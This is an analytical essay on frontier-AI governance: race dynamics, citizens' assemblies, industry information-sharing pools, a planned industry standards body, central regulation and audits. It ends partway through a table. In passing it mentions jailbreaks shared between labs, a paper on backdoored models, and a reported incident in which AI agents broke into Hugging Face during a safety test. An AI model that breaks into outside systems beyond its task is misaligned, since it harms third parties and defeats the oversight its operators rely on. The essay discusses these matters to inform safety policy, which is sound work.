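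Some American officials talk as if they were in a race of this kind. Austin quotes a Federal Trade Commission official on superintelligence: "We need to win this SI race absolutely, and we are winning." For someone who wants to win, a rival's slowdown is an opportunity. President Trump had also threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. Such a threat makes pacing together less attractive. If it reduced the score for pacing together from 4 to below 3, companies would race even in the original stag hunt.

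Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because it might ruin everyone, including the leader. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely a disaster is and how long a lead would last. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely and the lead would be permanent has good reason to score racing at 5.

Tang has also made a comparison that suggests assurance alone may not be enough. According to Lin Chao-yi (2026), writing in Chinese for the news site Newtalk, Tang argued that under voluntary pledges, whoever stops first is overtaken by rivals that are not obliged to stop. Tang compared this to the hole in the ozone layer before the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the chemicals that caused it. The treaty reassured its members, but it also restricted their trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. In the example, a penalty of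 2 for racing against a pacing rival would reduce the score from 5 back to 3 and restore the stag hunt.

Repetition can sometimes deter cheating as a penalty would. Suppose the companies choose again every year, and each will race permanently once it catches the other racing. A company that cheats gains 1 in the first year (5 instead of 4) and loses 1 in every later year (3 instead of 4). Cheating then brings no net gain if the company values each year at least half as much as the one before. Inspections matter because they expose cheating in time for the other company to respond. But if a single year of racing could secure a permanent lead, retaliation would come too late.

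### What to leave to specialists

In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), a record of an interview for Japanese television, Tang says that safe uses of AI such as translation should keep accelerating, and that they should get the computing power that would otherwise go into poorly understood systems. Somebody would have to decide which systems belong in which group, and that is partly a technical question.

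*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies should not diagnose technical incidents. Incidents usually need an answer sooner than an assembly can give one, and finding the cause takes specialised knowledge that members rarely have. Sharing the details with them could also spread dangerous information.

Emergencies are harder to assign, because officials have to act quickly but should not have unlimited power. The essay suggests that an assembly set the limits of emergency action in advance. For instance, it could decide what level of danger justifies shutting down a widely used model, and for how long. Officials would then act within those limits without waiting for a debate. Afterwards, an assembly could review whether they had kept to the limits, which would be accountability in Bovens's sense, not just participation.

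The same division of work would suit an agreement to slow AI. Citizens could set the acceptable level of risk, and evaluators could test whether a company's model exceeded it. Citizens could then judge whether the evaluators and the company had behaved honestly and properly, but would still rely on specialists for the facts.

In practice, values and facts are hard to separate. An assembly might decide that no company may release a model that makes it much easier for an amateur to produce a dangerous virus. Specialists would then choose the test, the volunteers who take it and the score that counts as "much easier". Each choice could make the rule stricter or looser, so the assembly would need to see the main options and their consequences.

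### How much power the citizens would have

Landemore's plan for a global constitution, which no court could enforce, has three stages. First, AI companies would use AI models to consult a large part of the world's population online and produce a draft within months. The plan relies on the companies for this because only they can reach so many people. People would then improve the draft by deliberating online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their results to a global citizens' assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. Landemore would prefer to start with the assemblies but fears there may not be time. The plan would give AI companies a large part in writing their own rules, although Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the last stage so that the companies do not own the result.

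*Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly that began in New York in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. The assembly took up climate first and planned to start on AI in early 2026. Patel and Wilson argue that national rules cannot control an industry whose power is global. They want to attach the assembly to existing institutions and social movements, which suggests they do not expect its recommendations to carry enough weight alone.

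The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly, wants to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the United Nations' next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It has also been designing a toolkit to help communities hold their own assemblies. These assemblies would give diplomats better evidence of what people want, but the diplomats could still ignore it.

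*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes using the government's buying power to give citizens more leverage. A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly chosen Americans, serving for two years, would consider model constitutions, the documents in which companies set out the values and rules their models should follow. After a three-month briefing, the council would select three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A company could sell a model to the federal government only if it had trained the model on one of the three.

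The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would check the submissions for serious gaps and test how models trained on each constitution behaved. It could reconvene the council if advances in AI made a constitution inadequate. Companies could refuse to take part, but they would give up federal contracts. Frazier expects few to refuse, and thinks large private customers would also come to prefer models that meet the standard.

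The design has a real incentive behind it, but the council would choose only how models should behave, not whether a company should build or release them. A company could pick whichever of the three constitutions restricted it least. Experts from government and industry would also prepare the briefing, which would give AI companies a chance to shape the members' views.

Randomly chosen citizens can hold binding power if the law gives it to them. In Michigan, a citizens' commission draws the electoral districts. *Bagenstos on sortition in the Michigan Independent Citizens Redistricting Commission* explains that the commission makes the final decision, and that the amendment that created it bars political insiders and guarantees funding and independent lawyers. AIRA would go further and give citizens an assembly to make rules for AI companies worldwide, with a committee to carry them out and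 a system of arbitration. But AIRA is designed as a non-profit, so without government backing it could bind only the companies that agreed to join. One Project's *How to Make AI* makes the broadest demand, for public control over AI's rules, goals, profits and ownership.

| Proposal | What citizens would decide | Why a company might comply |
|---|---|---|
| Global constitution (Landemore) | What AI should do and never do | Its reputation; access to joint research and chips |
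| Global Citizens' Assembly (Patel and Wilson) | Recommendations on AI | Pressure from institutions and movements |
| Constitution council (Frazier) | Three acceptable model constitutions | Federal contracts |
| Review assembly (*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*) | Whether institutions acted legitimately | Depends on the authority that receives the verdict |
| AIRA | Rules for AI companies | Its own agreement to join |

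### Assemblies and lasting groups

Some political scientists object that sortition is the wrong place to start. They see politics as a contest between organised groups, such as parties, unions and churches, in which losers accept the outcome because they expect another chance to win. They think supporters of assemblies instead imagine a calm discussion among individuals with no stake in the result. In their view, an assembly that disbands after a few weekends has no members to mobilise, makes no lasting bargains and leaves nobody responsible for defending its recommendations. These critics accept that occasional deliberation can supplement organised politics, but they think research on AI and democracy should concentrate on lasting groups of people who share a problem.

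One example is the US algorithm for allocating donated kidneys, whose history David Robinson tells in *Voices in the Code* (2022). Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donor families gained a part in it. The participants argued for about a decade over what was fair, then reached a compromise that most of them could accept. They took part because the result mattered to them, not because they had been drawn by lot, and they came to understand one another by meeting repeatedly.

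Landemore partly answers this objection by asking Meta to turn its past public forums into a standing global institution instead of running more one-off pilots. Frazier's council would also be permanent, and each new council could keep, amend or replace the constitutions its predecessor chose. But a permanent body with changing members still lacks the loyal supporters that a union or a party has. Patel and Wilson's plan to connect their assembly with social movements addresses that weakness more directly.

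Lasting groups have their own weakness, because the best organised are often the best funded. In AI, those include the companies themselves, while many people whom AI will affect do not know it yet and have no organisation to join. A lottery gives these people some chance of a seat. The kidney compromise also took ten years, and Landemore's plan is based on the fear that decisions about AI cannot wait that long.

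## The case for AI companies pooling what they know

Citizens' assemblies and readers of public records depend on someone else, usually the company that built an AI model, to discover that the model is dangerous. The company's staff test the model for weeks or months before outsiders see it, can examine its weights and training data, and can watch how people misuse it after release. A regulator or journalist generally learns of a new danger later and in less detail.

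The same flaw also tends to appear in several companies' models, because the companies use similar training methods and overlapping data. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others with little change. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic and OpenAI both belong, says in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that it helped notify researchers at other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its reports on security threats.

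If AI companies don't warn each other about a danger, each may have to learn of it from its own accident. Li Jia reports that during a safety test in 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-source AI code. Any rival that runs similar tests needs to know how this happened before its own agents do the same. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that companies should tell each other about near misses as well as incidents, so that they don't repeat each other's mistakes. Felstead also wants them to share safety methods that work, which would improve the weakest company's precautions and keep companies from paying for the same research twice.

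Felstead also expects cooperation to make the race between the companies less dangerous. Companies that worked together would gain a stake in each other's safety, and so a reason to keep their own standards high. Landemore and Tang hope for something similar, but they want a citizens' assembly to vouch for the companies, while Felstead thinks the companies can do much to reassure each other directly.

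In 2023, AI companies promised the White House that they would "work toward" sharing information on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, a pledge quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The wording is loose enough that a company could keep this promise for years without sharing any information.

### Why a company might stay silent

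Suppose five companies each discover one flaw that also affects the other four. A company that tells the others loses 2 (in arbitrary units), counting staff time, legal risk and embarrassment. Each of the others gains 1, because they can repair the flaw before it causes trouble. Each disclosure therefore benefits the group by 4 − 2 = 2 but leaves the company that makes it worse off.

If *k* of the other four companies disclose, a company gets *k* by staying silent and *k* − 2 by disclosing:

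| Other companies that disclose | Result if it stays silent | Result if it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

In every row, a company gets 2 more by staying silent than by disclosing. If each company decides alone, all five stay silent and get 0, although each would get 2 if they all disclosed. A company that trusted its rivals enough would cooperate in the stag hunt, but not here, because even if it is certain the other four will disclose, it gets 4 by staying silent and only 2 by disclosing.

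Reciprocity helps by making what a company receives depend on what it gives. If the pool admits only companies that disclose, a company nets 2 inside the pool and 0 outside it. But the members have to notice when a company holds back, which is hard because one that reports nothing may have found nothing. Suppose the pool expels a company for four rounds after catching it hiding a flaw. The company loses the 2 it would have netted in each round, or 8 in all. Hiding the flaw saves 2, so the company gains on average by hiding it whenever the chance of being caught is less than one in four.

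Reciprocity also works badly when some companies know much more than others, because the company with the most to share has the most reason to leave. If one company discovers three flaws and the other four discover one each, under full disclosure the first company loses 6 by sharing its flaws and gains 4 from learning the others', a net loss of 2. Each of the others has a net gain of 4.

Legal protection reduces what a company loses by disclosing. Suppose that legal risk accounts for 1 of the 2 it loses, embarrassment and lost commercial advantage for 0.5, and staff time for 0.5. Companies fear that regulators will treat their cooperation as a breach of antitrust law, which restricts dealings between competitors, and Felstead points out that this fear can deter them even if it is unfounded. A legal guarantee that removed the risk would cut the loss from 2 to 1, so each company would net 3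 if all disclosed. A company expelled for four rounds would then lose 12, while silence would save it only 1, so even a one-in-twelve chance of being caught would deter hiding.

At best, anonymity would remove the cost of embarrassment and lost commercial advantage, leaving only the 0.5 for staff time. But on its own it would undermine reciprocity, because members who don't know who contributed can't expel those who didn't. A go-between can solve this by keeping a private record of contributors and passing on their reports without names. Anonymity would still be weak in a pool of five, because technical details could identify the model, and even a member guessing at random among the other four companies would be right a quarter of the time.

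| Arrangement | Cost of a disclosure | Net gain for each if all disclose | Chance of being caught needed to deter hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity alone | 2 | 2 | 1 in 4 |
| Reciprocity and legal protection | 1 | 3 | 1 in 12 |
| Both, with anonymity through a go-between | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 28 |

A company might also benefit directly from its rivals' safety, since an accident at one company could lead to strict laws and angry customers for all of them. If each repair by a rival were worth 0.2 to the company that disclosed the flaw, a disclosure would earn that company 0.8. That would cover a cost of 0.5 but not 1 or 2. With enough protection, then, companies might share even if their rivals promised nothing in return.

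### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is the most developed pool of this kind. Its founders launched it in July 2023 and asked it to build secure ways to share safety information. The Forum later spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to settle what members could share and what legal protection they needed. All its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed the resulting agreement in March 2025. Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive the information.

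The agreement covers three kinds of information:

| Kind | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Anything that could undermine a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks; poisoned training data |
| Threats | Efforts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Who the likely attackers are; how they might get in |
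| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks; acting without human direction |

Capabilities of concern are probably the hardest topic for a company to discuss with its competitors, because a company that warns them its next model can plan a serious cyberattack also reveals how good the model is.

The agreement therefore limits what members may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all connected with safety or security. Members can use the information to detect threats, test models, strengthen safeguards, monitor systems for abnormal behaviour, do safety research, write internal safety policies, plan responses to incidents, and look for weaknesses in their own systems. A member that learns of a jailbreak may also generate artificial examples of it and train its own model to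 resist them. It may not use a warning about a rival's capabilities to plan a competing product, though this limit would be hard to enforce because engineers cannot unlearn what a rival has told them.

The Forum gives practical reasons for keeping the scope narrow. A pool for specific dangers can bring together the teams who work on them and can act on what they hear. In a broader pool, members might bury useful warnings under reports that nobody needs, or fail to send a warning because nobody is responsible for receiving it. Narrow terms also make it easier to protect trade secrets and stay within antitrust law. In the example with five companies, the aim is for each company to give up little when it discloses something and for the others to gain a lot.

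The pool, however, leaves out much of what worries the public. The Forum designed it mainly for threats to national security and public safety, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It does not cover hiring software that discriminates, for example. The agreement also makes disclosure safer but does not require it, so members may still be tempted to learn from what others disclose without sharing anything themselves.

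Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the Forum deals with that temptation. Felstead observes that very few details of the sharing mechanism are public, and the Forum's published descriptions of it do not mention anonymous reports or a penalty for members who withhold information. The Forum reports that information from the first year led to concrete safety improvements at its members.

*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors and loyalties in AI models, argues that the agreement lacks government participation and the legal protections companies need to share sensitive information. The Forum says it did establish legal protections. Both claims can be right, because a contract that stops members from suing each other over a disclosure doesn't protect them from prosecution by a government.

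The paper proposes an information sharing and analysis centre, a kind of body banks already use to warn each other of cyberattacks. Its members would include xAI, which is outside the Forum, as well as the large cloud computing companies and American security agencies. The US Department of Homeland Security would guarantee that companies could share information about attacks on AI models without breaching antitrust law. This would address the legal risk, but companies might share less if the FBI were a member. The Forum is itself exploring how to share information with governments and other frontier companies.

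### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Members of a pool don't have to act on the warnings they share. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would also set standards.

In an essay published in July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led body modelled on FINRA that would examine frontier models before release and, if necessary, slow the whole industry down (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). ChinaTechNews' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026) explains that technical experts would staff the body and the industry would fund it, but the US government would oversee it. Hassabis thought most of the money would have to come from the industry because the body would need excellent engineers and enough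 computing power for large tests, according to The Straits Times.

*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that the essay prompted talks between the three companies. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, they were already talking when Dario Amodei publicly called on 12 September for AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing.

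The companies first wanted to set up the body with the government. Li reports that the draft executive order stalled after the heads of Meta and the chip maker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, opposed new controls. Gold adds that Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027.

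According to Li, the authority would have four main tasks. It would support tests by outsiders before a model's release, and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and decide who is qualified to audit them. Making the promises specific could matter a great deal, because no one can check a promise to test a model "thoroughly" until someone has specified which tests the company must run and what result would count as a failure.

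The planners had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some planners doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models.

The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to the Chinese financial news site JRJ (2026). Li names Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, among the others under discussion for senior posts, and Beth Barnes, the head of the evaluation group METR, as a possible scientific adviser. Nobody had yet contacted some of the people under discussion.

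On 29 September the White House published a voluntary accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord focuses on independent audits and internal controls and keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation. The accord could give the planned authority more to do, since someone has to decide which auditors are good enough. It also brought in Meta and Nvidia, whose heads had opposed new controls, but signing did not commit them to joining the authority.

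In early December 2026 the authority was still only a plan. There was no public report that it had opened, chosen a chief executive or published any rules.

### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

FINRA is a private organisation, but nearly every American brokerage that deals with the public must by law join it, and a firm it expels can no longer do that business. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can discipline FINRA if it neglects its duties.

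| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | Nearly every brokerage that deals with the public | Nobody |
| Public supervisor | The SEC | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the business | Not set out |

Compulsory membership matters most when a rule is expensive. Suppose membership in the authority is worth $50 million a year to an AI company because it reassures customers, and a new safety rule would delay a model at a cost of $200 million. The company would do better to leave. A brokerage, for which membership is compulsory, would have to obey or close. A voluntary body can therefore enforce only rules that cost a member less than its membership is worth, and the rules that would stop a dangerous release are likely to be among the most expensive. Large customers and insurers could raise the value of membership by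 refusing to deal with companies outside the authority.

A supervisor matters because the members who pay for a self-regulatory organisation may persuade it to go easy on them, or may use its rules to burden their competitors. The SEC can refuse to approve a FINRA rule on either ground, and a firm that thinks FINRA has treated it unfairly can appeal to the SEC, which is independent of the industry.

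Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits, not a regulator controlled by the White House. The concern is reasonable because the president has threatened to punish companies for slowing AI development, and an authority that answers to him might have to relax its standards. But keeping the White House out would not make the authority independent of the companies that founded it, so Gadinis's argument for independence is also a reason to protect it from them.

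### The charge that it would protect incumbents

In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American AI companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times, Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them and whose interests they would serve. Li reports a similar worry within the industry, that the authority could become a barrier to new competitors and leave developers of open-weight models with little say in its standards.

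Even a fair standard can favour large companies, because much of the cost of meeting it does not depend on a company's size. A $5 million audit is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. The larger company could sincerely support such a standard and still gain from it.

A standard might also require things that open-weight developers can't do, such as monitoring how people use a model or withdrawing it if it proves dangerous. A company can do both while the model runs only on its own servers, but not once thousands of people have downloaded it, however careful the developer was before release. Supporters of the standard could reply that this makes open models riskier. The dispute is then about whether the benefits of open models justify that risk, and companies that sell access to closed models are poorly placed to settle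 it.

A members-only pool raises the same difficulty. A jailbreak that works on the members' models may also work on DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek would not get the warning. But as the example with five companies shows, members have less reason to contribute if everyone receives the warnings anyway. Excluding outsiders therefore encourages members to share, but it also gives them an advantage over companies that cannot join. Opening the pool to any developer willing to disclose on the same terms would preserve the incentive to share and weaken the charge.

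The companies' reply has to be inferred from their statements and plans. Hassabis presents industry funding as a way to attract the experts and provide the computing power that the work requires. The Forum says it is working to bring other frontier companies into its pool. The planned authority would use capability thresholds to decide which models need evaluation, sparing small developers whose models fall below them. Li reports that the standards could later apply to Meta and the open-source developers outside the first round of evaluations if their models reached the thresholds. The three companies also initially asked for government involvement, which makes it less likely that they meant to form a cartel, though established firms in other industries have sometimes welcomed regulation that kept out competitors.

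The thresholds would not exempt open-weight developers for long. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If so, open-weight developers would cross a fixed threshold about four months after the leading companies. They would then face standards their competitors had written, unless the authority had already given them a vote.

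## The case for a central regulator

An AI company that dislikes a rule of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI can leave the authority, but it cannot escape the law as easily. A central regulator could demand the results of every safety test, fine companies that hid them and keep dangerous models off the market, whether or not the companies had agreed to cooperate.

Companies can refuse voluntary testing. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Three months earlier, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had argued that testing should be compulsory. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration must certify. Under his proposal, a qualified outsider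 would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

A public authority can also lawfully keep secrets. To judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, testers need to know which steps an amateur would fail at, and some of that knowledge is classified. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that no private company can match the federal government's classified intelligence and its expertise in biological and nuclear defence. But these assets are spread over many agencies. In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) notes that the Center for AI Standards and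 Innovation (CAISI) lacks the clearances and channels needed to use them.

Few people can examine a frontier model, and a country that spreads them over twenty organisations may not have a complete team in any of them. A single regulator could bring these people together, though it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. OpenAI proposes special hiring rules so that CAISI can recruit quickly and pay well. Khan replies that such rules speed up hiring without closing the pay gap. Many recruits would have to come from the companies they would examine, so the regulator would need cooling-off periods and rules on conflicts of interest.

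The regulator would answer to elected politicians, who answer to voters. This gives voters only rough control, because people rarely choose a government for its AI policy. It is still more control than they have over AI companies, whose heads they don't elect.

### When many bodies watch the same company

Supporters of a central regulator also worry that when many bodies share responsibility, some problems will be no one's responsibility. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that many British regulators deal with some of the harms AI can do but that no single body coordinates them. People harmed by AI may therefore be unable to get redress. The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions. It also wants AI companies to bear more of the liability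 they now pass on to the businesses using their models. Its main concerns are discrimination, privacy and redress, so its regulator would need quite different staff from Amodei's.

Overlapping duties can fail as well as missing ones. Suppose several watchdogs could investigate the same suspicious model. Investigating costs a watchdog 1, and every watchdog gains 5 if anyone investigates. A lone watchdog will do it, for a net gain of 4. When there are several, each would rather leave the cost to another, a problem that game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. If *n* watchdogs cannot coordinate and all behave alike, each settles on a probability *q* of doing nothing at which investigating and waiting are worth the same:

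5 − 1 = 5(1 − q^(n−1))

The left side is the gain from investigating. The right side is the gain from waiting, which is 5 unless all the others wait too. Each of the n watchdogs therefore waits with probability q, where q^(n−1) = 1/5, and the chance that nobody investigates is q^n.

| Watchdogs | Chance that each one waits | Chance that nobody investigates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
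| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |

The danger comes more from a lack of coordination than from the number of watchdogs. A public list of who is investigating what would remove much of the danger. Several watchdogs can also catch more faults than one can. If three watchdogs each miss 30% of faults independently, together they miss only 2.7%, while a single better regulator that misses 10% has no other watchdog to catch those faults. The argument for a central regulator therefore supports giving someone the job of coordinating oversight, but not necessarily giving one body all the work.

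### One institution or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examined the same choice at the international level, using the history of other international bodies. It found two main advantages in a central organisation. Such an organisation would have more political power than separate, smaller ones, and governments could take part with fewer resources, which matters most to those with few diplomats.

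They weigh this against the risk of creating a slow and brittle institution. If it is badly designed, or a powerful interest captures it, there may be no other body to fall back on. A central organisation also has to choose between wide membership and strict rules, because strict rules deter countries from joining and lax rules achieve little. A treaty on frontier AI that both the United States and China would sign might be too weak to slow either of them.

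Other effects depend on the institution's design. One is forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body suits it best. Rich countries did this when they moved intellectual property from a United Nations agency with weak enforcement into the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization. A central body can prevent forum shopping, but the practice sometimes frees an issue that has got stuck. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could do good, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist for now, and advised watching whether the separate bodies learned to organise themselves.

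A national regulator largely avoids the choice between breadth and depth, since companies in its territory can't decline to join. But it can still be too slow, because a legislature may take years to amend a statute, while AI companies release new models every few months.

### What Ostrom's communities had

Elinor Ostrom, whose work underlies much of the theory of distributed governance, described governance as polycentric when many decision-makers act independently but take account of one another. In the Nobel lecture *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), Ostrom reviewed studies of policing in American cities. Small and medium-sized forces generally served their neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, but crime laboratories benefited from scale. Testing a frontier model is more like laboratory work, because it takes expensive equipment and rare specialists. Local bodies may be better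 at noticing that a tutoring chatbot misleads pupils, which is more like patrolling a neighbourhood.

*Governing the Commons* (1990) lists eight conditions that Ostrom found in long-lasting systems for managing shared resources. Few of them hold for frontier AI.

| Ostrom's condition | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits to the resource and its users | Partly: few companies build the models, but almost anyone may suffer from them |
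| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Weakly: companies earn the profits, and the public bears much of the risk |
| People under the rules can help change them | For companies more than for the public |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Weakly: companies mostly choose their own evaluators |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | In some laws, but not in the voluntary schemes |
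| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | Mostly missing |
| A government that lets users make their own rules | Yes, in the United States for now |
| Small bodies nested within larger ones | Partly: state, national and international bodies exist, but with weak links |

The communities Ostrom studied also had time to correct their rules. Farmers who shared a canal could try a rule for a season, see who cheated and adjust it the next year. Trial and error works when mistakes are small and visible, as many everyday failures of AI are, but it works badly when the first serious mistake could be a catastrophe.

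Some of the successes Ostrom studied also depended on the state. In 1937 the city of Pasadena sued other users of the Raymond Basin, a groundwater reserve near Los Angeles that was being drained faster than it refilled. The court asked state engineers to determine how much water the users could safely take. The users then negotiated cuts, and the court made their agreement binding and appointed a watermaster to monitor it. AI companies that agree on safety standards have no comparable court or monitor.

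### Two federal blueprints

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for US federal oversight of AI, eight days apart. Both plans would require outside examination of the most capable models, but they differ on whether the government should be able to stop a release.

OpenAI proposes that Congress build a national framework on recent laws in California, New York and Illinois, then override state laws on the same risks. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had the staff. A company would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, but it could release the model against CAISI's advice. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. For example, if five companies finished models in the same month and CAISI could evaluate only three in time, the other two could reach the public without an evaluation.

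Khan objects that the rule binds companies least when the regulator is busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Khan accepts that it is legitimate to try to keep a government censor from standing between a company and its customers. But a company can go ahead with a release despite a published warning, and a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe that follows.

Khan's other main worry is that Congress could override state laws before a federal regime is ready. An override takes a single vote, but there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. California's law is already in force, so overriding it early would replace working rules with unfinished ones. The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined. Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government still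 had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

Anthropic (2026) would require companies to engage a qualified outside evaluator. One of its several options for giving the government power over releases would let an agency act if a company skipped the required evaluation, used an unqualified or biased evaluator, or released a model that the evaluator found to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The law could limit the agency to these grounds and require it to seek a remedy in court, which could issue fast or provisional orders in an emergency. These limits address the danger Gadinis raised, that a White House could use a regulator to punish companies it dislikes.

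| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the models | CAISI before release; certified private assessors periodically | Qualified outside evaluators, perhaps later a government agency |
| Can the government stop a release? | No | Yes, under some of the options |
| If nobody completes the evaluation | The company can release the model once the deadline passes | The agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases |
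| State laws | Congress overrides them for the same risks | Congress overrides them only if the federal rules are at least as strong |

Both companies are proposing rules for themselves. Khan notes that OpenAI's definition of safety covers catastrophes but leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud, the subjects of most AI regulation. The UK committee's regulator would start with two of those three subjects.

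### Private checkers with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a middle course in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required results, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete on price and method. The government would check the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients did badly. Amodei names this approach as an alternative to a government testing agency.

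The scheme lets the state use technical skill that it cannot hire, but it depends on the state being able to see results. Suppose the clients of a lax private regulator have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those of a strict one have a 0.1% chance. After ten years, there is still about a 90% chance that the lax regulator's clients have caused none. To tell the two regulators apart sooner, the state would have to inspect their methods, which requires the same technical skill that it cannot hire.

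California enacted a much weaker version when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set out how it will designate "independent verification organizations" and when it will suspend them. These organisations will have to report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding. AI companies do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, a court can consider an audit that followed a recognised standard, but the audit does not settle the case.

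Earlier drafts of SB 813 offered companies more and would have created a larger institution. One draft would have given AI products certified by a private body immunity from civil claims for harm, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A company could then have gained a great deal by finding a lenient certifier. The bill as it stood in January 2026 would have created a state AI commission, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The final law includes neither the immunity nor the commission, and Senator McNerney's office describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework".

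Newsom signed a companion law the same day. It requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from auditing compliance with state AI law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association said they would add to a patchwork of standards. Illinois went further with a law signed in July that makes annual independent audits compulsory for major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

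### What an audit can find

A duty to have an audit means little unless the law specifies how deep the audit must go. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels that describe what an auditor can detect at each depth.

| Level | The auditor's work | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks, mostly on one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
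| 2 | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
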